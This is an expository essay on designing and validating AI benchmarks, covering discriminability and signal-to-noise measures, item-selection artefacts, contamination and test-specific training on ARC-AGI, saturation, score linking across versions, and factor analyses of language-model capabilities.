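Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) wrote *Signal and Noise* to help developers who train small, cheap models before deciding how to train a large one. Their main test used models from an earlier project, DataDecide. For each of 25 collections of text, DataDecide had trained small models of several sizes and a larger one with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. The benchmark's decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which this was true.

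Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores at its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by the mean of those scores. Neither number predicted decision accuracy well alone, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79. The ratio accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks.

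The study covered 30 benchmarks, and some of its results suggest ways to improve a test. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with a measure of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. Only testers who can see the model's probabilities can use this method.

Using only the 16 parts of MMLU with the highest ratios also raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test. Heineman and colleagues conclude that larger benchmarks are not necessarily better, and suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty items. They found that 10 of the 20 parts of MMLU with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about seven of MMLU's 57 parts would be in both groups by chance.

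The conclusion about size also needs qualifying because every checkpoint answers the same items, which means the noise in this ratio leaves out the effect of choosing different ones. Wang makes this objection to judging results by training curves. A small set of items can give very stable results during training and still be a poor sample of the ability. The study is good evidence about choosing training data with small models. To apply the ratio to finished frontier models, whose checkpoints outsiders cannot test, a tester would have to replace the training noise with noise from repeated runs and resampled items.

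### The Discriminability Score and AIME 2024

Qian and colleagues applied the Discriminability Score to 15 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, using 11 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families. The scores ranged from 0.11 for ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, to 0.79 for OmniMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Qian and colleagues recommend a minimum score of 0.2 and consider anything above 0.4 good.

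AIME 2024, a competition for American secondary school students, came third with 0.74. The models' mean score was 19.39%, with a standard deviation of 14.83 points, and 51 of the 55 pairs differed by more than 2 points:

(14.83 / 19.39) × √(51 / 55) ≈ 0.74

But this benchmark has only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so under the 2-point threshold a lead of one problem counts as a meaningful difference. The standard error of a model's score near 50% is about 9 points. An ordinary unpaired test, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, gives a significant difference in only about 25 of the 55 pairs, and a test designed for small samples would give fewer. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's own score is uncertain. They give a 95% interval of 0.54 to 1.19 and attribute it to the score's sensitivity to the set of models.

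MATH-500's Discriminability Score was only 0.16, and Qian and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect. Its standard deviation was 11.9 points, not much less than AIME's, but its mean was 71.5%. With 500 items, its standard error is about 2 points, so the spread between models is roughly six times the sampling error, compared with only twice for AIME. MATH-500 is therefore better at telling these 11 models apart, despite its much lower score.

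Dividing by the mean also makes the score depend on whether one counts successes or failures. If the same results are expressed as error rates, AIME's score falls to 0.18 and MATH-500's rises to 0.39, which reverses their ranking. A measure of separation should rank benchmarks the same way whether results are reported as accuracy or error.

None of the four measures shows much about how well a benchmark separates two frontier models if the measure is calculated over many weaker models too. On ARC, the 11 models ranged from 57% to 95%, but the top five were within 1.8 points of each other. Adding an even weaker model would increase the spread without separating those five. The signal in the signal-to-noise ratio is especially vulnerable because it depends only on the best and worst models.

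Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, calculate how much information a benchmark gives about models in a chosen range of ability, so a designer can choose the range that contains the frontier models. They also show how much the choice of task can matter. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored within 3.9 points of each other on MATH-500, but scored 35%, 94% and 49% on a task that required them to write formal proofs. They argue that a benchmark becomes obsolete only when most models score above 90%, not when the top few do. That is reasonable for a test meant to grade all models, but an AGI benchmark also has to rank the top few.

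### Separation made by selection

A designer can easily increase all these measures through the choice of items. Suppose the designer keeps only the 56 items on which A and B disagreed. B now scores 64% (36 of 56) and A scores 36% (20 of 56). The gap has grown from 4 percentage points to 29, but the selection adds no evidence that B is better, and the paired test still gives a z of 2.1. Someone who saw only the new totals and treated them as independent would calculate a z of about 3.2.

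Selecting items by how models performed on them can even create a gap between equally capable models. For example, two models might each have a 50% chance of solving every item in a pool of 1,000. The designer expects the larger model to be better and keeps only the items that it solved and the smaller one failed. About 250 items remain, on which the larger model scores 100% and the smaller one 0%. If both models take these 250 items again, both will score about 50%.

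Real methods are less crude, but they carry some of the same risk. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), a system that generates safety tests, rates each item's separability as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass it. The formula resembles the one for information but lacks the slope. If every model guesses on an ambiguous item and half guess right, the item gets the highest possible rating, even though its slope is zero and it carries no information about ability.

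*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method that takes each item's slope into account and keeps the items that give the most total information across a given set of models. This avoids the guessing problem if the slopes are accurate, but it fits the selection to those models, so the items may all be too easy for stronger ones. AutoBencher also searches for topics that spread out the scores of a given set of models, so its separability for those models partly results from the search.

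Qian and colleagues tested item selection on their 15 benchmarks. They kept about 35% of the items, preferring those that spread the models out and those on which larger models in a family did better than smaller ones. The average Discriminability Score rose from 0.34 to 0.47. The new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, only slightly above the 0.91 from a random 35% of the items. Choosing items of medium difficulty gave the same Discriminability Score and correlation as their method, as expected from the information formula, but the ranking varied more between samples.

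They also tried the selected items on three models that had not been used to select them. These models moved by an average of one place in a ranking of 14. This was not a demanding check, because the three had ranked 9th, 12th and 14th on the full benchmarks and belonged to the same family as some of the models used for selection. It should have caused concern that the new model Qwen2.5-32B-Base scored 5 points less than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on the full knowledge benchmarks but almost 20 points more on the selected items. The selection rule favours items on which larger models score higher, so the selected test may partly reward size.

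Deniz and colleagues have stronger safeguards. They use one group of models to guide the writing of items, a second to select them, and a third, which includes frontier models, for the final ranking. They also repeat the whole process with different random choices and compare the rankings from the two sets of items, because a model that one set favours by luck probably won't be favoured by the other.

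They rescale the correlation between these rankings to run from 0 to 1, then combine it with the share of model pairs more than 1 point apart. Two unrelated rankings therefore get 0.5 for stability, and a benchmark that separated every pair but ranked the models at random would get an overall quality score of 0.67. Reporting the correlation and the separation individually is safer.

Fresh items are a good check only if the tested models' answers play no part in choosing them. Otherwise the selection recreates the artificial gap. The designer should fix the rules for writing and filtering items, produce a second set, and run the paired test on that set alone. Scores will probably change, but the order of the models should mostly stay the same. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) cites one precedent, a 2019 study by Benjamin Recht and others in which accuracy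 shifted on new test sets but the ranking of models remained stable.

Even a designer who selects items honestly can weaken an AGI benchmark by keeping only those that separate the models. Items that every model fails don't separate them, so the designer will delete those items. If no current model can store long-term memories, every item on memory storage will disappear, and the remaining test will rank the models without measuring an ability they all lack. The designer can instead keep such items and report them separately from the ranking.

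## Leaked items, practice on similar tasks, and saturation

A model can lead its rivals by a wide and statistically significant margin because its developer prepared it for the test. Preparation raises a score in three main ways. Test items or their solutions may leak into the training data, which is called contamination. The developer may also train the model on many similar tasks, or engineers may build a system around the model just for this test.

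### What preparation does to a comparison

Suppose two models, Beech and Poplar, can each solve 40% of a benchmark's 100 items without preparation. Poplar has had none. Beech's scores depend on its history:

| Beech's preparation | Original items | New items of the same kind | New items, special harness removed | A different test of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
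| 20 items leaked | 52% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Practice on similar tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Harness built for the test | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% |

After the leak, Beech solves the 20 items it has memorised and 40% of the other 80, for a total of 52. Both 70% figures are invented, and real cases are less clear-cut because practice usually improves other skills a little. A real gain in ability would raise the score in every column.

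Leaked items favour newer models, because the leaks are more likely to have happened before their training ended. Scores may then rise over time even if the models have not improved. Practice on similar tasks favours developers who care about this benchmark and can afford the training, so a model from a rival that spent its money elsewhere looks less able. A special harness favours whichever model has one, though Poplar might gain just as much if it were given the same harness.

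A score on public items can be meaningless. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 by replaying moves people had made.

Specialised systems are harder to judge because they do solve new items. According to ARC Prize, the best commercial model in December 2025 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, while a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers scored 54%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one such system, built by the company Poetiq. The system has a model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, corrects the errors and combines several attempts. When an observer objected that this approach might not transfer to real work, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was designed for general use.

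A year later, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the ARC Prize contest. That is close to the best commercial model's score in 2025, although the two were tested on different hidden puzzles. The model is about 1/2,300 the size of the open model behind Frieder's contest entry. Its score does not imply that it was nearly as intelligent as the commercial models of 2025.

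### Colour codes and lookalike puzzles

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 to resist memorisation, with puzzles that differ from one another and a private set for official scores. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize nevertheless says it believes that frontier models had trained on a dense sample of such puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally".

Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzle grids as numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or the colours the numbers stand for. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta. The official puzzles use these same colours for 3 and 6. A solver who had never come across ARC-AGI would have no reason to think of them.

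This is convincing evidence that Gemini's training data contained ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising because the first public puzzles have been available since 2019 and any program that draws them needs the colour code. The remark doesn't show that private puzzles leaked or that Google trained on puzzles deliberately. It also doesn't show that familiarity raised the score, since knowing that 3 is green isn't enough to solve a puzzle. It is also only one example from one model, while ARC Prize's claim covers frontier models in general.

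A tester could learn more by swapping the numbers that represent a puzzle's colours or replacing them with letters. The puzzle's rule rarely depends on which symbols are used, so a large drop in the score would suggest that the model relied on the familiar format. If the score stayed the same, the tester still couldn't rule out practice on similar puzzles, because a developer could have included recoded puzzles in the training.

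No private item has to leak for practice to work. ARC Prize describes a simple loop:

1. A model invents new puzzles like the public ones.
2. A model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the loop starts again.

Once a model has practised on millions of puzzles, almost any private puzzle will resemble one it has already solved. This lowers what Chollet calls generalisation difficulty, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of efficient learning. Such practice requires answers that a program can check and private items that are similar to the public ones. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 met both conditions.

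Practice does not guarantee a high score. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 contest with a 4-billion-parameter model that trained on generated puzzles and then trained further during the test, but it solved only 24% of the private puzzles. Larger models can presumably gain more from the same method.

### The case of Claude Opus 5

Developers rarely disclose whether they trained a model on tasks similar to a benchmark's, so outsiders must rely on indirect evidence. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of the games became public.

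Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The model scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same genre, but the results on Witness can't establish what data Anthropic used.

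Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The puzzle with common mechanics may not have tested novelty, and one bad result on an unusual game may be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve more broadly on Witness, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

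The two gains are hard to compare because the benchmarks have different scales, and ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency, so scores climb steeply once a model begins to play well. Stating a game's rules before making a move is stronger evidence of practice, because a player who has not yet moved can only be drawing on other games. People do this too, but rarely on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Opus 5 probably reasons better than Opus 4.8 and also benefited from practice, but this evidence isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

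### Keeping items secret

A held-out set is the main defence against leaks. ARC Prize requires every company whose model it tests to agree not to retain the semi-private items, and it leaves web search off because a search could put an item online. It acknowledges that some items may still leak over time.

This protection can leave a benchmark with missing results. In June 2026, ARC Prize decided not to run private items on Claude Fable 5 under new data-retention terms. Its results table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for that model, one of the strongest of the summer, though it lists scores on the two older benchmarks. ARC Prize was right to follow its own rule, because a leak would have affected every later comparison.

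ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private items. It reasons that models do better on public items because they have seen them, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private items have become familiar too. But the gap also shrinks when models approach 100% on both sets. And if one set is harder, a gap doesn't show that anything leaked. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, though ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private games. Sol may have practised on the public games, or those games may be easier than ARC Prize thought.

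A designer can avoid this ambiguity by writing one pool of items and splitting it randomly into public and private sets. The sets will then be about equally hard, and a model that does much better on the public items has probably seen them.

However, randomly assigning items to the public and private sets makes practice on similar items more effective, because the private items then resemble the public ones. Because of its experience with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize instead made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately different from the public ones. A designer with the resources should have two private sets, one that matches the public items and one that doesn't. The matching set can help detect leaks, and the other makes practice less useful. Even the second set offers limited protection, since all ARC-AGI-3 games use the same screen, controls and assumed knowledge, and a developer can invent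 varied practice games within those limits.

Keeping test items secret does not stop developers from building systems specifically for the test. To guard against this, ARC Prize limits its main leaderboard to trusted sources and requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month from model access. It expects a company with many paying customers to face pressure to build a model that works generally. That is reasonable, but such a company can still train its model for well-known benchmarks, especially if high scores attract customers.

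### New items and traces of old ones

Items written after a model's training ended cannot have leaked into its training data. But they take a lot of work to produce if each one needs checking and a human baseline, as the ARC-AGI-3 games did. A program can generate thousands of items, but a developer can imitate the program and generate practice items just as easily. Generated items may also differ only in their names and numbers, so a model can solve them all by learning one method.

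Designers can also place a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search for the string to find those files and delete them from their training data, and testers can check whether a model can complete it. A model that completes the string has seen some text containing it, though not necessarily the items. The model may have seen the items even if it fails this test, because people copy questions without the string or post them as pictures. Canary strings help developers avoid training on the benchmark by accident, but a developer who wants to train on it can ignore them.

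Comparing old items with fresh ones gives a numerical estimate of a leak's effect. Suppose a new model scores 72% on 200 old items and 60% on 200 fresh ones. The fresh items may simply be harder, so the tester also needs an older model whose training ended before the old items were published. If that model scores 55% and 50%, the estimate is

(72 − 60) − (55 − 50) = 7 points

This method assumes that the fresh items are harder by the same amount for both models. If all four scores are independent, the standard error is also about 7 points, so the apparent leak could easily be noise. Each set would need about 740 items for a 7-point effect to be significant, though pairing the two models' answers would reduce that number. The method also can't detect practice on similar tasks, which raises scores on old and fresh items alike.

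### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November

ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly untouched to nearly solved in a little over five months. These were the record scores on the semi-private games in 2026:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Early June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
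| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | | 100% |

Progress was not steady at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two models released in the spring, both below the launch record.

Some of the later rise comes from changes in the test. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed the prompt to invite models more explicitly to keep notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The increase from 0.5% to 1.5% therefore reflects both a better model and a better prompt.

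The jump from 30.2% to 99.9% between July and September also reflects a change of harness. With the Standard harness and high effort, as in Opus 5's test, Astra scored 54.8%, still a very large gain in under six weeks. The items were private, so leaks probably don't explain most of the gain, but outsiders can't tell how much came from practice on similar games.

### The 2026 contest and three ceilings

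ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and four teams passed the 85% target. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that benchmark remains unclaimed.

The winning systems run offline, so they can't look up answers or send puzzles to an outside company, but contestants did build them for the test. In Frieder's entry, which scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The rise from 24% to 91% shows how good specialised systems with limited hardware have become at these puzzles, but it is poor evidence about the general ability of the models inside them.

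Scores on the public leaderboard also tend to be too high, because contestants see them during the contest and can keep whichever version does best. Teams submitted almost 12 entries on average. If a team submits 12 equally good versions and luck typically moves each score by 3 points, the best score will be about 5 points too high on average. A final ranking on separate private items removes this advantage.

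Frontier models have saturated ARC-AGI-1 and are close to saturating ARC-AGI-2. Ten of the 2026 releases in ARC Prize's table have the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%, and may all be failing the same faulty or ambiguous puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, these ten score between 89.2% and 95.8%. If the semi-private set has 120 puzzles, like the public one, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the differences could be noise.

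Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the models being compared. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer rank the leading models when they use the adapter, but it still separates weaker models very well. In the same table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4%, Grok 4.7 scores 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8%.

### Decisions to make before launch

A designer should state in advance what a nearly perfect score will mean. ARC Prize said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that AGI had arrived, so it could say the same about Astra in September without appearing to change its standard. It explained that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. But it had also described its official leaderboard as a way for the public to sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence, and many people will take 100% on such a scale to mean that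 models have reached that level. Listing the missing abilities beside the scores from the first day would have been clearer.

The statement should also specify the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 became saturated in September with the adapter, but the record with the Standard harness is still 81.2%. Without a rule fixed beforehand, people can choose whichever result suits their argument.

Designers can retire a benchmark on a set date or after a certain result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announced that 2026 would be the benchmark's last year in an official contest and that the top score would win the grand prize. A fixed date gives everyone time to prepare, but it may come too late. ARC Prize plans to release a new version roughly once a year, and a model came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 in less than half that time. ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. A designer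 could also remove the test from rankings once paired tests can no longer distinguish the best models of three developers. The successor should be nearly ready by then.

When a new version replaces an old one, people will want to know how scores on the two compare. Exam boards solve this with anchor items, which appear in both versions. Item response theory gives each anchor a difficulty on the old scale, b_old, and another on the new scale, b_new. A common method then converts abilities (θ) from the new scale to the old one:

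θ_old = A × θ_new + B

A = SD(b_old) / SD(b_new)

B = mean(b_old) − A × mean(b_new)

SD is the standard deviation. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale and −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on the new one. The old difficulties are spread twice as widely, so A = 2 and B = 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. A model with an ability of 1.5 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5 on the old one.

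Anchors need better protection than other items because developers have had longer to find them. If newer models have seen the anchors, the anchors will look too easy on the new scale. This raises B and makes every model tested on the new version seem more capable than it is. A designer should keep the anchors private and drop any whose difficulty has shifted much more than that of the rest. Anchors must also suit both generations of models, so the best candidates are usually the hardest items of the old version. Once the best models solve all of those items, the anchors can no longer link those models' scores.

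ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 can't share items, since one consists of grid puzzles and the other of games. Evaluators can instead run the same models on both versions, as ARC Prize often does, and use those models' scores to link the two. The same method works when only the test conditions change. Retesting all six earlier models with the new prompt would have cost about $40,000, but retesting one would have cost roughly $7,000 and given at least an estimate of how much the prompt had raised the scores.

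## Whether the scores reflect one general ability

A benchmark can distinguish clearly between models and have no leaked items, yet still measure something other than general intelligence. Few designers check for this thoroughly. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, drawn from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut the papers to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the final set and answered 21 questions about each paper.

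The reviewers found evidence of validity in 53.4% of papers, but their standard was low because they also accepted arguments that the tasks were realistic. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for a similar ability, 32.4% with human performance, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but researchers dispute nearly half of those definitions. These figures are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

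Bean and colleagues recommend that designers:

- define the ability and measure its parts separately
- keep unrelated skills, such as formatting, from affecting the scores
- choose items that represent the whole range of the task
- explain the limits of any data they reuse
- check for contamination and keep a held-out set
- report uncertainty and use statistical tests
- analyse the errors that models make
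- argue for the benchmark's validity, partly by comparing it with existing tests

### What agreement between tests shows

If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Scores on tests of different abilities should correlate less, which is called discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis, applies both ideas to mathematics benchmarks. If scores on one mathematics benchmark predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on a history quiz, we have no evidence that the two benchmarks measure mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

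Suppose a designer has two tests of learning, one with new games and one with an invented language, and two tests of knowledge, a history quiz and a law exam. The designer gives all four to the same models and calculates the correlation between each pair. The table shows one good result and two bad ones:

| Pair of tests | Good result | Everything agrees | Mislabelled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and language (both learning) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
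| History and law (both knowledge) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Games and history | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Games and law | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Language and history | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Language and law | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

In the good result, scores on tests of the same ability agree much more than scores on tests of different abilities. When scores on all the tests agree, the designer has no evidence that learning and knowledge are separate abilities in these models. In the last column, the games behave like a test of knowledge, perhaps because they resemble published games described in some models' training data.

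The results in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) include a real case like this. Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag, the test of common sense, as a reasoning test, along with two sets of mathematics problems. HellaSwag correlated only 0.45 and 0.58 with the mathematics problems, but 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had classified as a reading test. HellaSwag therefore measures something closer to reading than to quantitative reasoning.

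Scores on two tests may also correlate because both tests are multiple choice. To check, a designer can test each ability in two formats. If scores for different abilities in the same format correlate more strongly than scores for the same ability in different formats, the format has too much influence on the scores.

### One factor or several

Four tests have only six correlations between them, but 12 tests have 66. Factor analysis summarises them by assuming that a few hidden quantities, called factors, produce the agreement. With one factor, the formula is

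score = loading × factor + remainder

The scores are standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each model has its own value of the factor, and each test has a loading, which shows how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The rest of each score comes from noise and anything specific to that test.

If one factor accounts for all the agreement between tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings on that factor. Tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor explains a share of each test's variance equal to the square of its loading, here 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. If the actual correlations are far from these products, explaining them probably requires another factor.

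Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking intelligence tests. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four narrower abilities, but found only one, a mixture of reading and knowledge.

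Some of the difference between models and people comes from better measurement, because noise weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human tests at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, while the median for their model tests was 0.97. If the human tests were that reliable, the average correlation between them would rise from about 0.48 to 0.59, which would close nearly half of the gap with the model tests. The choice of model tests may account for much of the rest, since nine of the 12 used questions from MMLU and none tested spatial ability.

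More recent models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. The paper treats this as strong evidence for a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this pattern, since it predicts scores on many benchmarks from one number.

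In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and reached a different conclusion. Three factors explained 82% of the variance: reasoning, comprehension, and language modelling, which is the ability to predict the next word. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single ability. However, the three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could still lie behind them. The sample was also very small for 27 tasks, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

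Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted held-out answers. A general factor alone predicted them somewhat less well. The most flexible structure fitted the data most closely but predicted poorly, which suggests that it had fitted noise. This is the strongest of these studies, and it supports the view that models differ mainly on a general factor, but that each benchmark also measures something specific to it.

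Scores can show a general factor even if the models have no single general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes an old rival explanation from psychology, in which each test draws on many small abilities and tests correlate because they share some of them. For language models, these might include reading English and following formatting instructions. The factor also describes only differences between models, so it cannot reveal an essential ability that they all lack.

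### Ability or size?

If someone tests children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and running, the scores will correlate strongly because older children do better at all three, even if vocabulary and running have little else in common. Differences in model size might likewise make AI models' scores on different tests correlate. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters.

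Kearns argues that other researchers had mistaken size for a capability, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" to separate them. It has two parts:

capability = weight × log(size) + individual difference

benchmark score = S-shaped function of (loadings × capabilities + error)

Larger models tend to be more capable, but two models of the same size can differ in capability. The S-shaped function lets scores level off near the score expected from guessing and near 100%. An ordinary factor model leaves out size. The other main rival, observational scaling laws, compresses the scores into a few dimensions and uses these to predict performance on other tasks. Kearns objects that this method doesn't account for errors specific to one benchmark, so it treats them as part of a model's capability.

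Kearns fitted these models to the scores of 4,395 open language models, with sizes from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores covered 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems in reasoning and language. The table shows how much of the variance that the factors explained came from each of the largest ones:

| Version | S-shaped scores | Size included | Largest factors |
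|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Factor model with S-shaped scores | Yes | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The table shows that the dominant factor disappears once the scores follow an S-shaped curve, before size enters the model, although Kearns concludes that including size exposes the factor as illusory. Including size improved two indices that account for both fit and simplicity, but made the overall fit slightly worse. The three largest factors still correlate with size, so the method has not fully separated size from capability.

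A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more informative. The average correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts. Most of the agreement therefore remains, but it does not necessarily reflect a general ability, since models of the same size also differ in how much text they trained on and how well their developers trained them. And if larger models really are more capable, removing the effect of size also removes some real ability.

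Kearns also tested prediction by holding out each task in turn. The average error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two figures is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and pairing the errors by task doesn't change that. About 70% of the difference comes from a single task. The structured capabilities model is a sensible way to combine two lines of research, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it predicts better than observational scaling laws.

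### Why models are awkward test subjects

Researchers who use factor analysis on people usually assume they have sampled separate individuals from a fairly stable population. Language models do not fit this assumption. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few base models, so a thousand entries may provide much less evidence than a thousand people would. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, reducing their sample from 3,862 models to 591, and got similar results with larger samples. But their final filter compared names and sizes, so it could miss two models with the same base but quite different names.

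Even unrelated models learn from overlapping text, and their developers aim at the same well-known benchmarks. Companies may also release only the models that did well in internal tests. If a designer keeps only distinct frontier models, few remain. With 10 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.05 to 0.89.

Models also improve together over time, which can create a correlation that no single generation shows:

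| Model | Reasoning test | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 20% | 30% |
| Older model B | 30% | 20% |
| Newer model C | 70% | 80% |
| Newer model D | 80% | 70% |

Within each generation, the better reasoner knows less, so the correlation is −1. For all four models together it is 0.92.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looks for this effect by grouping models by release date. On four benchmarks, the largest shared dimension explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The paper suggests that models specialised in reasoning weakened the general factor, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. With so few models, even four unrelated tests would give about 60% on average, so little can be concluded from the 64%.

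A designer can reduce these problems by comparing models of similar date and size, keeping one model from each family, and repeating the analysis when a new generation appears. But similar models have similar scores, so noise makes up more of the differences between them and weakens the correlations unless the tests are long.

A developer could get better evidence by training copies of one model on different skills and seeing which scores rise. If practice on new games also raised the score for learning the invented language, but not the law exam score, this would be good evidence that the two learning tests depend on the same ability. None of the studies above ran such an experiment, so they can show which scores are correlated but not why.

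### Tests that repeat other tests

A new test that puts models in the same order as existing tests adds little information. Li and colleagues give the example of MMLU, whose ranking of models had a 94% correlation with the rankings from earlier benchmarks such as the school science test ARC. Their novelty measure compares a test's actual ranking with the one predicted from older tests. Existing history tests scored 0.05 on this measure and economics tests 0.13, while the topics that AutoBencher found scored 0.39 and 0.43. AutoBencher chose topics partly for their novelty, so higher scores were expected.

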